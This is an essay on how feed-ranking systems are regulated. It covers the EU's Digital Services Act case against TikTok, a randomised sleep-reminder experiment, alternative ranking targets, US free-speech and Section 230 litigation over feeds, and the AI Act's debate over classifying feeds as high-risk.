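No law yet requires a company to run a two-year trial across forty markets, and companies are unlikely to run one otherwise. The Digital Services Act is looser, requiring the largest platforms to assess their own risks and take effective measures against them. The European Commission's investigation of TikTok, which began in February 2024, is the best evidence so far of how well this requirement works for a feed.

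### The cases against TikTok

The Commission issued three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026. One, in July, concerned the safety of minors' accounts. The other two concerned the feed and the features around it. In both, the Commission alleges that TikTok failed to assess risks properly under Article 34 and to reduce them effectively under Article 35.

The February findings are about addictive design, meaning infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission thinks TikTok's screen-time tools are too easy to dismiss, and that its parental controls take time and skill that parents may not have. It wants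 TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt the recommender.

TikTok told Gizmodo that these findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless". Its more substantial argument, reported by RTÉ, is that scientists disagree about the effects of screen time, so users should make their own choices. TikTok cites a 2025 UNICEF study that found no clear evidence that screen time directly harms children's mental health. This is a reasonable objection to a limit on hours, but a weaker answer to the charge that TikTok ignored night-time use, because a risk assessment is how a company would find out whether such use matters.

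In November the Commission alleged that TikTok's "For You" feed leads people who watch videos about sadness, isolation or body image into long runs of similar ones. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, reports that investigators chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, including "what I eat in a day" clips. They analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, and concluded that TikTok's method of spacing out similar videos doesn't work, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while.

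The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to explicit preferences, stop using viewing time to choose videos, and make its controls easier to reach (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). That would be a big change. TikTok starts by inferring new users' interests from signals such as how long they watch, while other social networks start by asking them whom they want to follow (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026). TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it already gives users direct control.

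Neither set of findings is final. TikTok can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides, and a decision against it could bring a fine of up to 6% of its annual worldwide revenue.

Officials told Martin that they didn't need the exact algorithm to test the feed, but had to keep their methods secret so that platforms couldn't game them. That worry is reasonable, since Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the Commission's tests resembled real teenagers' use, which was the main weakness of earlier tests with automated accounts. A regulator could announce in advance what it will measure and what counts as a pass, keep its test accounts secret during the investigation, and publish its methods with its decision.

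### What TikTok's risk assessment measured

TikTok's own 2025 risk assessment covers repeated exposure, which it calls "concentrated content", under online engagement risks. Isola (2026) reports in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that TikTok rated the severity of these risks as medium-high and their probability as "likely", which gave an inherent risk of medium-high. TikTok rated the risk remaining after its safety measures as medium.

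A single set of ratings covers overuse, repeated exposure, social comparison and dangerous challenges, for both minors and adults, so a reader can't tell whether the improvement concerns a thirteen-year-old who keeps getting diet videos or an adult who stays up too late. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law had the same difficulty with TikTok's "medium" rating for fundamental rights, because TikTok gave no substantive information about the underlying assessment (ECNL (2026)).

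TikTok's main measure against repeated exposure is what it calls dispersion. It uses a model to try to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on themes that it permits but considers potentially harmful in quantity. TikTok doesn't disclose how many similar videos it tolerates. As evidence for the medium rating, it cites its removal of 20,766 user-reported videos under its policy on suicide and self-harm and 57,325 under its policy on dangerous challenges between the third quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025.

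Isola objects that dispersion deals with videos TikTok doesn't remove. Suppose a girl who lingers on sad videos gets 200 videos a day. Dispersion cuts the number about sadness from 80 to 20, and in both cases one of them breaks the rules. If she reports that one and TikTok removes it, the count is the same with or without dispersion, although her exposure has fallen by three-quarters. The count could even fall when dispersion works, because people who see fewer such videos have fewer to report.

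TikTok also says 2,619,937 people in the EU were filtering out keywords or hashtags in March 2025. That is fewer than 2% of its users there, and the number doesn't show whether the filters kept out unwanted videos.

TikTok had better data than this. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compares the company's EU assessments with internal documents from American lawsuits. TikTok had found that 19% of users aged 13 to 15 and 25% of those aged 16 and 17 were active between midnight and 5 a.m. The Commission says the company disregarded this kind of indicator.

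The company had also tested its screen-time tools, but it limited how much they could reduce use. A senior executive would accept a 5% drop in time spent among groups such as minors and heavy users. The top tenth of teenagers spent more than 242 minutes a day on the app, so for someone at that threshold the permitted reduction was about 12 minutes, and a tool that saved an hour would have failed. Most of the documents come from plaintiffs, some are several years old, and the companies say they haven't yet had a full chance to present their side.

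*Senators demand answers from TikTok About 'depraved' experiment* (Carville, 2026) describes a confidential 2023 document showing that TikTok tested dispersion by withholding the safeguard from a control group of 10% of its American users, or about 15 million people. One was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022, within a month of being randomly assigned to the group. His account had received thousands of videos about sadness, hopelessness and suicide. Nobody can know from one case whether dispersion would have saved him, but comparing the two groups could show how much it reduces repeated exposure, a figure missing from the EU assessment.

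### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

A company can introduce a safety measure in good faith and still make things worse. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analyse an experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms, with over 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, mostly under thirty seconds long, telling viewers in a friendly way that it was late and time to sleep.

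From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform added a bonus to the ranking scores of these clips for a random 10% of its users, but only between one and five in the morning. The bonus made a clip more likely to appear but did not guarantee it, and it stopped once a user had received one. In a sample of 100,000 people from each group, 18.5% of those with the bonus received at least one clip, compared with 2.3% of those without it.

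Late-night use was 14.75% higher and total use 2.18% higher in the group with the bonus. Most of that group never received a reminder clip, so the effect on those who did must have been much larger. Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use nearly doubled among people who received one because of the bonus. People who never opened the app at night used it no more than before. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

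The researchers think the recommender learned from the campaign. Suppose it has predicted that a man doesn't care about celebrities. It rarely shows him any, so it collects little evidence that the prediction is wrong. Then the bonus puts a video of a famous actor in his feed at two in the morning, and he watches to the end. The actor is telling him to go to bed, but the system treats the view as evidence that he likes celebrities. After its next update, it shows him more of what fans of celebrities tend to watch. He stays up later watching, which gives the system more data of the same kind.

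Feeds did change in that direction. The share of gaming videos, which the platform's celebrity fans also tend to watch, rose by almost 4% and stayed there for eight weeks, while the share of videos about books fell by 2.4%. But Luo and colleagues infer the retraining from small changes like these. Gaming made up about 4% of recommendations, so the average user in the group got less than one extra gaming video among the day's 400. In almost every category, people also became more likely to play the videos they received. That could mean the system had got better at choosing within categories, or that the celebrities had put people in the mood for more entertainment. Either way, the increase in use is well established, because the platform assigned people at random.

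Legislators could easily require something similar. If a law obliged platforms to show every teenager a reminder at midnight, a company could report that it had shown fifty million reminders and never learn that the reminders kept teenagers up. The Chinese platform could detect the effect of its intervention because it had a comparison group. Anyone who mandates an intervention should therefore require the company to measure the behaviour the intervention is meant to change, in people with and without it, and to keep measuring after it ends.

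The form of the reminder matters too. A full-screen pause doesn't have to compete with other videos for attention, and a charming celebrity was perhaps poorly suited to persuading people to stop watching. A company could also leave people's responses to safety messages out of the data that trains its ranking. In the *Digital Addiction* experiment, limits people set for themselves did reduce their use.

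### What a feed could aim for instead

If TikTok stopped relying on viewing time, it would need another way to rank videos. Tom Cunningham and colleagues from industry and universities reviewed the options in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024). They found strong evidence that ranking by engagement increases user retention, and some evidence that adding other signals increases it further. Changes to ranking had seldom affected well-being or polarisation enough for an ordinary experiment to detect. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge has since detected a small effect on polarisation, but none on well-being.

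Companies already survey users about the content they see. YouTube asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counts the time they spend on videos they rate four or five as "valued watch time". A model then predicts how everyone else would have answered. In 2020 Facebook asked users which posts were good or bad for the world and trained a model to demote the bad ones. The New York Times reported that the first version reduced objectionable posts but also led people to open Facebook less often, so the company adopted a weaker one.

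**Quality ratings** are based on a post or its source instead of the viewer's response. After the 2020 election, Facebook temporarily gave more weight to its internal scores for news publishers. Cunningham and colleagues found that using measures of quality can increase retention. Quality ratings are easier to defend for news, which has some professional standards, than for videos about everyday life.

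Another approach favours posts that people on both sides of a divide approve of. Suppose 90% of left-wing viewers and 10% of right-wing viewers like post A, while 45% of each group like post B. If the groups are the same size, 50% of all viewers like A and 45% like B. A rule that multiplies the two groups' approval rates scores A at 0.09 and B at about 0.20, so B ranks first. X uses a more elaborate version to decide which Community Notes, the corrections that users write, appear under posts. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge included a feed of this kind.

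A company that ranks for long-run retention will sometimes accept a drop in use at first. Facebook's analysts reported in 2022 that when they sent some people fewer notifications, those people initially used the app less, but the loss faded over the following year and turned into a gain. If the company had relied on a two-week A/B test, it would have rejected the change.

Welfare thresholds are the most radical option because they can require a system to recommend nothing. For example, Uğurel and Yabe's travel recommender suggests an outing only if it will probably be worth the journey. They also define a second threshold, which allows a suggestion only if the user can expect to lose little compared with the best alternative.

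A feed would weigh the value of a video against the value of the viewer's time. Suppose the system estimates that a video is worth 2 to a student, with a normally distributed error and a standard deviation of 1. At eight in the evening, the time it takes is worth 1 to her, so the video has an 84% chance of being worth watching. At one in the morning, when she needs the sleep, the same time is worth 3, and the chance falls to 16%. With a threshold of 50%, the feed would play the video in the evening and stop at night.

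| Target | Likely cost in engagement | How people could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | Small if surveys only supplement engagement; larger if they override it | Creators beg for five stars, or the company asks flattering questions |
| Quality ratings | Possible loss at first, possible gain in retention later | Poor sites imitate the look of good ones |
| Approval across divides | A few seconds a day in trials that also included other rankings | Accounts pose as political opponents, or creators post only what offends nobody |
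| Long-run retention | Often a loss at first and a gain later | The company makes leaving more costly |
| Welfare thresholds | Potentially large, since the feed sometimes stops | The company assumes that users' time is worth very little |

None of these targets suits every harm. Ranking posts by approval across political divides would not reduce diet videos that people of all parties enjoy, and a feed that follows stated preferences would keep showing them to a girl who asks for them. There is also little public evidence about how any of the targets affects teenagers. This is a reason for the law to specify the required result and let the company choose the target.

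By contrast, the Commission's demand that TikTok stop using viewing time restricts what its model can use. TikTok could comply by predicting likes and shares instead, which might well give users much the same feed. But an inspector can quickly check whether a model uses viewing time, while measuring results takes months. Partly for this reason, Dittmer (2026) calls for binding design standards in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* Dittmer, who wrote about Amnesty International's research on TikTok, argues that the Digital Services Act never made clear enough what companies have to achieve.

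### Making the duty testable

A duty to "reduce risks to mental well-being" is too vague for anyone to show that a company has breached it. A regulator could instead require that, of teenagers' accounts that have played three videos about extreme dieting, no more than 2% receive more than ten others in the next hour. These figures are invented, and a regulator would need evidence to choose real ones, but a rule like this would let the regulator check whether a company had complied.

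Exposure to harmful content is quick to measure but only indirectly related to welfare. Night-time use is more closely related, and users' answers about their sleep or mood are closer still. A regulator would do best to track at least one measure of each kind, because a feed judged only on how many diet videos it shows a girl could meet the target by showing her videos about cosmetic surgery instead.

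The company would also need a comparison group, because exposure and sleep change for reasons unrelated to ranking, such as school holidays or a new trend. The Knight-Georgetown Institute proposed in *Better Feeds* (2025) that platforms keep some users out of design changes for a year or more and publish the results. For a duty on ranking, the company could give a small share of users a feed ranked by their stated preferences, so that a regulator could continuously measure the effect of engagement ranking.

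TikTok's withheld safeguard shows how such a group can go wrong. Axios' *TikTok pressed by senators over experiment that withheld safety measures* (2026) quotes the two senators who wrote to the company. They accepted that testing for effectiveness is common practice, but objected that TikTok "appeared fixated" on whether safety would reduce engagement. The internal document does mention the need to measure the effect on daily active users.

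The group's size supports their suspicion. If 2% of accounts without dispersion fell into heavy repetition, about 11,000 accounts in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a reduction to 1.5%. TikTok's control group was more than a thousand times larger. A company needs millions of people mainly to detect very small changes, such as a slight drop in daily use.

A law that required comparison groups should therefore cap their size, forbid companies from removing existing protections from minors, and require companies to end the test for any account that shows signs of danger. Giving the comparison group a feed that the regulator expects to be safer would be easier to justify. The group would still need monitoring, because people who stopped seeing rude posts in one trial became lonelier.

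Outsiders have to be able to check the results. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request internal data from very large platforms to study systemic risks or the measures against them. They apply to the regulator in the country where the platform is based, which for TikTok is Ireland. Under detailed rules that took effect in October 2025, researchers can ask for the results of a company's A/B tests, but they can't make the company run a new one. If TikTok has never compared night-time use under two rankings, researchers can't get that comparison through Article 40. Companies can also make access difficult. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

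The University of Luxembourg's *TikTok under the DSA* (2026) explains that very large platforms must also undergo independent audits. The platforms pay for an audit every year, but the fee must not depend on the result. An auditor could confirm that a company had assigned users at random, had counted all of them, and hadn't switched to measuring a different outcome after seeing the data. If the company never named an outcome, the auditor could still confirm that it held meetings and wrote a report, but not that its safety measures work.

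### Who has to prove safety

In July 2026, before the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, the Commission's expert panel recommended that companies, rather than regulators, parents or young people, bear the burden of proof (Schaefer, 2026, *Europe's plan to protect kids online goes beyond an age ban*). Ursula von der Leyen defended the idea by saying that in Europe "whoever develops the product is responsible for its safety".

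Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission has to show that a company's assessment or measures fell short. Dittmer thinks this puts regulators at a disadvantage because they have to rely on the companies' own reports. Nearly three years after the investigation of TikTok began, the Commission still has no final decision on the app's feed.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is uncertain. Suppose a trial with 500 teenagers in each group finds that a new ranking worsens mood by 0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from an improvement of about 0.09 to a harm of about 0.15. If the regulator must prove harm, it loses because the interval includes zero. If the company must prove that any harm is smaller than 0.05, the company loses because the interval includes harms up to about 0.15.

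The rule also gives a company a reason to run large studies, since the company has to prove safety. If the regulator had to prove harm instead, a small, noisy study would suit the company because it would probably find nothing significant. TikTok could easily run a study with about 6,300 people in each group, which would have an 80% chance of ruling out a harm of 0.05 standard deviations if the ranking has no effect.

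No trial can show that a feed does no harm at all, so somebody has to decide how much possible harm is acceptable. Testing more outcomes also makes a harmless feed more likely to fail at least one test. If it had an 80% chance of passing each of twenty independent tests, it would pass all of them about 1% of the time. With 14,700 people in each group, that would rise to about 82%. Regulators should either name a few outcomes or demand much larger trials.

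Patrick Grady of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, objected to the breadth of the panel's plan, which also covers games and AI companions. He told Schaefer that most concern is about specific features on a few platforms, and that these services support children's rights to expression, play and information. A heavy burden of proof would be hard to justify for a small forum with no recommendations, which might be unable to run a trial with thousands of teenagers. Galissaire, by contrast, criticised the plan by arguing that companies have less reason to make their services safe for everyone if only children's access is restricted.

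A company also can't prove the long-term safety of a feed before anyone has used it, but it could release the feed in stages, starting with a small group of adults and expanding only if the results stayed within the limits. It couldn't run a new trial every time it adjusted a weight, but it could test the extremes of a range, for example with the weight on predicted comments at 2 and at 15, and then use any value between them unless monitoring showed a problem.

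Fines come too late to protect the teenagers who use a feed during an investigation. The regulator has a quicker remedy if the company already keeps a comparison group on another feed. When the main feed misses its target and the comparison feed meets it, the company has to move minors to the comparison feed until it can show that it has fixed the problem.

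## What free-speech and liability law allow in the United States

If an American regulator ordered a company to move teenagers to a different feed, the dispute would soon reach court, where the company could raise two defences. The First Amendment limits government restrictions on speech, and it covers the ordering of posts if that ordering is the company's own expression. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information provided by someone else. This blocks many lawsuits over what users post, and companies argue that it also blocks lawsuits over how they rank those posts.

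### What the Supreme Court left open

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws that restricted how large platforms could remove or demote posts. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and YouTube, challenged both. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the US Supreme Court sent the cases back because the lower courts hadn't worked out everything the laws covered. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion also explained how the First Amendment applies to a platform's main feed.

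Kagan compared platforms with newspaper editors and parade organisers, who express something by deciding what to include. When Facebook and YouTube apply their written standards to decide which posts to show and in what order, "they are making expressive choices". The First Amendment protects those choices even though the platforms accept nearly everything people submit.

In a footnote, the Court declined to address feeds "whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online", without regard to any independent standard for content. Justice Amy Coney Barrett explained why such feeds might differ. When people decide to remove posts that promote a certain candidate, an algorithm they write to find those posts carries out their choice. It is less clear that anyone has chosen a message when an algorithm shows each user whatever it predicts she will like.

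Engagement optimisation falls close to that gap. A company that demotes false claims about vaccines has made a judgement about them, but one that shows each viewer whatever will hold their attention longest may send the same claims to one person and astronomy to another without having a view on either. Companies accused of bias or harm often reply that their feeds only follow what users want, and the more convincing that reply is, the more it weakens their claim that the feed is their own speech.

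Real feeds are rarely so passive, because someone has to choose the weights. Critics who want to hold companies responsible can cite Li and Gao's point that the weights express a platform's values, but a company's lawyers could also cite it to argue that ranking is editorial. A feed that favoured trustworthy sources, or posts that both sides of a political divide approve of, would have a stronger claim to protection. The First Amendment may therefore give more protection to the feeds critics prefer than to the ones they want to restrict.

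*In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* (McBrien, 2024) argues that the decision mainly protects a platform's enforcement of its own content rules. McBrien is a lawyer at EPIC, a privacy group that supports limits on feeds. The digital rights group EFF opposes such limits but agrees that the justices didn't decide whether the First Amendment protects curation based only on users' behaviour.

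### Two appeals courts and Section 230

Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old from Pennsylvania, died in 2021 after trying a "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. TikTok had recommended a video of the challenge on her "For You" page. Her mother sued, and TikTok cited Section 230 in its defense. In August 2024 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit relied on *Moody* to rule against the company. The court reasoned that if curating a feed is a platform's own expression, then a recommendation is TikTok's speech as well as the video maker's, and Section 230 doesn't cover a company's own speech. The judges noted that the case might have been different if Nylah had searched for the video. They sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether TikTok was liable.

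The Fourth Circuit took the opposite view in *M.P. v. Meta* in February 2025. M.P.'s father, the pastor Clementa Pinckney, was one of nine people whom Dylann Roof murdered at a church in Charleston in 2015. She argued that Facebook's ranking had helped to radicalise Roof by showing him racist material. The court held that Section 230 barred her claim because arranging posts is part of publishing them, much like an editor's choice of what goes on the front page. The Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal in October 2025.

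The editor of a poetry anthology expresses something through her selection, even though she didn't write the poems. If a poem hurts a reader, the Third Circuit's reasoning would let the reader sue her for recommending it, while the Fourth Circuit would regard the lawsuit as really about the poem. On the Fourth Circuit's view, a platform could have both Section 230 and First Amendment protection, because the first depends on who provided the harmful information and the second on whether the selection is expressive. On the Third Circuit's view, a company that claims its ranking as speech loses Section 230's protection for it.

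### California's law on feeds for minors

California's SB 976, passed in 2024, bars companies from giving an "addictive feed" to users they know are minors without a parent's consent. Companies must also offer parents a way to switch off personalisation and a daily time limit, set to one hour by default. From 2027, they must assess whether users are minors.

The law defines an addictive feed as one that selects or ranks users' posts based on information associated with the viewer or her device. It makes exceptions for searches and for posts or authors she has expressly asked to see. The definition covers personalisation whatever its purpose, so a feed that used a girl's history to predict which videos she would later be glad to have watched would need a parent's consent. A list of the most-commented posts would not need consent if everyone saw the same list.

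NetChoice first challenged the whole law, and the Ninth Circuit rejected most of that challenge in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Nelson, 2025). The court reasoned that some feeds express a platform's message while others reflect users' revealed preferences, so a court had to examine each company's feed separately. Google, Meta and TikTok then sued on their own behalf. Meta (2025) said in its complaint that its "expressive choices" affected all its feeds.

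In *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (5 August 2026), Judge Edward Davila refused to block SB 976's rules on feeds. The companies had described their message as roughly "we think you will find this interesting". Davila replied that they weren't deciding what was interesting, because a model predicted it from users' behaviour. He called the result "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". A company makes a moral judgement about content when it bans hate speech, but not when it shows someone cat videos because a model predicts they will like them. SB 976 leaves companies free to ban hate speech.

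The companies also argued that moderation and personalisation are inseparable. Davila examined their systems and found that the two could be separated, because each company first removes or demotes posts that break its rules and then ranks the rest for the individual user. Davila also concluded that employees' choice of engagement as the objective didn't make the ranking expressive.

This last step is open to challenge. An editor who prints whatever sells the most copies is still an editor, and courts don't usually ask whether she cares about the stories. The companies can also point out that in *Moody* the Supreme Court described Facebook's and YouTube's feeds as personalised and still found protected choices in them. Davila answers that one expressive element doesn't make a whole feed expressive. The Court has not decided how much of a feed the protection covers.

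| Decision | How it treats ranking | Section 230 | First Amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) | TikTok's own expression | No defence for the recommendation | Relied on *Moody* to call it expression |
| *M.P. v. Meta* (2025) | Publishing what others wrote | Bars the claim | Not the basis of the decision |
| Davila's order (2026) | A mirror of the user's interests | Not at issue | Doesn't protect the personalisation |

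Lawyers had expected companies to gain First Amendment protection wherever they lost the protection of Section 230. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* suggests that Davila's order casts doubt on that expectation. If one court treats a recommendation as the company's own act and another rules that it is not expression, the company could lose both protections.

On 21 August Davila also refused to suspend the rules during the companies' appeal, because they hadn't shown that complying would cause irreparable harm (MLex, *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law*, 2026). The companies then asked the Ninth Circuit to block enforcement (MediaPost, *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations*, 2026). In early October, California argued in reply that personalised feeds are habit-forming and harm children (MediaPost, *California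 To Court*, 2026).

Courts have blocked other parts of SB 976. In 2024 Davila blocked its limits on night-time notifications, partly because a sports site could still notify a teenager at midnight that her team had won, while Facebook could not. The Ninth Circuit later blocked a rule that would have hidden like counts from minors by default, because it singled out one kind of content. Notifications and like counts both convey information, and the courts treated them as speech, even though they may look more like product features than ranking does.

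New York's SAFE for Kids Act, also from 2024, similarly requires a parent's consent for personalised feeds and for notifications between midnight and six in the morning. It takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules; she published a draft in September 2025. New York also led a group of states that supported California in court, because a defeat for SB 976 would threaten its own law.

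### The free-speech objection and the design reply

Mackey (2026), in *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*, describes a joint brief by EFF, the Center for Democracy & Technology, and the Wikimedia Foundation. The groups argue that SB 976 violates the rights of teenagers as well as companies, because teenagers need a parent's permission to receive recommendations of other people's speech. Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, adds that the law makes it harder for minors to find lawful content efficiently.

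Davila thinks they can search for it, but search works only for people who know what they are looking for. A boy who has never heard of bouldering won't search for it, and one who is starting to wonder if he is gay may not want to ask his parents to approve a feed that might show him other people's experiences. A time-ordered feed would still show him posts from accounts he follows, but he would have to find those accounts first.

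Supporters of the law reply that it regulates how videos are selected, not their subject or point of view. Every video remains available, and the limit applies equally to personalised feeds about chess and dieting. EPIC distinguishes between clearly expressive decisions, such as removing hate speech, and maximising engagement without regard to content. On this view, choosing the next video to prolong a session is product design, as autoplay is. The argument is more convincing for autoplay, because a company can remove it without changing which videos it recommends. Techdirt (2026) objects that SB 976 covers practically any algorithmic recommendation, which goes well beyond features that make an app hard to put down.

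Even if ranking is speech, some safety duties could survive. Courts apply a less demanding test to laws that aren't concerned with content, requiring that they serve a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression and not restrict much more speech than necessary. Texas failed that test in *Moody* because it wanted to change the balance of opinions, but Kagan wrote that many other interests could meet it. Protecting teenagers' sleep could plausibly be one of them.

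A duty defined by what posts say would face a stricter test. A limit on how many dieting videos a feed may show a girl would be easy for an inspector to check, but an American court would ask whether it was the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. The state would also bear the burden of proof. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because the research showed only correlations, not that the games caused harm. That standard would be hard to meet for social media, given how much researchers disagree about its effects on adolescents. The European panel proposed nearly the reverse, that companies should have to prove their services are safe.

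### The trials of 2026

People who sue over a feed try to avoid Section 230 by challenging the product instead of the posts. The Ninth Circuit accepted this approach in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Three young men had died in a car crash after one of them used a Snapchat filter that displayed their speed. Their parents argued that the filter encouraged dangerous driving, a claim that didn't depend on anything a user had published.

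In the Los Angeles trial of early 2026, a plaintiff identified in court papers as K.G.M. applied the same theory to social media. The 20-year-old Californian had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She said that features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications had made her use them compulsively and contributed to her depression and anxiety. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. Jurors saw internal documents about attracting young users and heard Mark Zuckerberg questioned about Meta's past targets for time spent on its apps. Meta attributed her difficulties mainly to her family life, and YouTube denied that its service was social media. The judge told the jury not to hold the companies responsible for the content of users' posts.

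In March the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million, half as compensation and half as punishment, with Meta responsible for 70%. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and YouTube followed within days.

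The jury considered each service as a whole, so its verdict doesn't show whether Instagram without personalised ranking would have been safe enough. A ranking system's design is also harder to separate from users' posts than a speed filter's. Endless scrolling probably wouldn't have kept K.G.M. on Instagram if the posts had bored her, so the companies can argue that any harm came partly from what other people posted.

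In the same week, a New Mexico jury found against Meta and imposed $375 million in civil penalties. The state had accused the company of misleading the public about the safety of its services and of failing to protect children from sexual exploitation. State investigators had used accounts that posed as children. Because the state sued under consumer law, it could rely on Meta's public statements and didn't have to prove that a particular app had caused a particular girl's depression. A separate claim that Meta had created a public nuisance went to a judge. In early August, a New Mexico court issued a further order against the company (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*).

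*The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit let about 2,400 other lawsuits proceed on 10 August. Meta wanted the court to apply Section 230 before any trial. The judges said they had no jurisdiction at this stage, because Section 230 can be a defence to liability but doesn't give a company immunity from being sued (Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*). They did not decide whether the law protects the features at issue. Four states demanding $1.4 trillion from Meta were due to go to trial on 18 August.

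School districts have had less success in California's courts. Four of them, from California, Florida, Washington and Rhode Island, sued Meta, Google, Snapchat and TikTok over the effects of pupils' mental health problems on schools. A state appeals court agreed with a lower court that the districts could not pursue claims for negligence and nuisance (Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*).

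### Damages afterwards or duties beforehand

A jury in a case like K.G.M.'s decides whether a company treated one person carelessly. It hears about her life in detail but learns little about the users the same feature helped. A regulator can weigh the harm to some users against the benefit to others and act before anyone is hurt, though its staff may know the service only from the company's reports.

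Lawsuits are better at forcing companies to disclose evidence. American lawsuits made public TikTok's figures on night-time use, which its European risk assessment had left out. But a company that settles early may keep its documents private. The threat of lawsuits can also discourage companies from doing research, since a study that finds harm may be shown to a jury. A duty to run such studies prevents companies from skipping them to avoid that risk.

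Damages also give a company little guidance on design. Meta's share of the Los Angeles award, $4.2 million, equals about eleven minutes of its 2025 revenue. If 2,400 plaintiffs each won $6 million, the companies would owe $14.4 billion and have a strong reason to change their products. But they still wouldn't know whether to remove autoplay, change the ranking or add a warning, and they might choose whatever looked best in court. A regulator can specify a result and check whether the company achieves it. A judge can do something similar by ordering changes, but usually only after years of litigation.

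The First Amendment also limits laws that require companies to assess risk. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked part of another California law, which would have made companies report on whether their services could expose children to harmful content and plan how to reduce that risk. The court objected that the state was forcing companies to give opinions about which content is harmful. An American version of the EU's risk assessments would probably face the same objection wherever it covered content.

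A duty to measure how many teenagers use an app after midnight, with and without personalised ranking, has a better chance of surviving a free-speech challenge because it requires companies to produce numbers. It might still fail, since Davila's 2024 ruling on SB 976 also blocked a requirement to publish figures about young users. Lawmakers could have companies give the numbers to a regulator in confidence, which would at least avoid forcing them to speak to the public.

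## What classifying feeds as AI would change

European legislators have worried less about compelled speech and argued more over which law should impose a duty on feeds. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add the largest social media feeds to the AI Act's list of high-risk systems. Companies may release a system on that list only if it meets requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. The list in the final Act, adopted in 2024, did not include feeds.

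### The vote and the objections

The amendment covered AI that very large social media platforms use to recommend user-generated content. It would not have covered Netflix's film suggestions, Amazon's product rankings or the feeds of smaller social networks. The European Parliament (2024) reasoned in the accompanying recital that these platforms can strongly influence online safety, public opinion and elections because so many people use them. It expected the AI Act's technical requirements to help companies with their risk assessments under the Digital Services Act, and it wanted the same authorities to enforce both laws.

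The idea came from Green lawmakers, according to *EU’s AI Act self-employment provisions raise social media scope-creep questions* (Bertuzzi, 2024). The Parliament also wanted the documentation for every high-risk system to describe the system's main optimisation goal in easy-to-understand terms. A social network would have had to state, for example, that its feed maximises predicted viewing time.

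The technology industry opposed the change. The trade association CCIA Europe argued in *Towards a balanced and future-proof AI Act* (2023) that recommender systems merely personalise what people see and pose no significant risk "per se". It also objected that the Digital Services Act already required the largest platforms to assess and reduce the same risks, that two sets of enforcers might clash, and that a provider's size does not indicate how risky its system is.

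The worry about enforcers was weak, since the Parliament had already assigned enforcement to the authorities in charge of the Digital Services Act. The point about size is right for an individual user. If a feed seriously harms one user in 100,000 each year, each user's risk is the same whatever the size of the service. But a service with 100 million users would harm 1,000 people a year and one with 100,000 would harm one, so a regulator has good reason to start with the larger service. Söderlund, Engström and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating high-reach AI*, use "high-reach AI" for systems whose risks come largely from how many people use them. They point out that the final AI Act takes reach into account for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

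The more serious objection was that the AI Act would duplicate existing rules. In October 2023 DOT Europe (2023), which represents large internet companies, told negotiators that the Digital Services Act "adequately regulates" the recommender systems of very large platforms. The first platforms had been under those duties for about two months, so this was a prediction. Three years later, the Commission still has not made a final decision on TikTok's feed. The AI Act might not have worked faster, because a regulator would have needed much of the same evidence.

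### Ways back onto the list

The Act does treat some AI used in employment as high-risk, including systems that control "access to self-employment". Bertuzzi suggested that this vague phrase could bring social media feeds back into the high-risk category, since many people earn a living from what they post.

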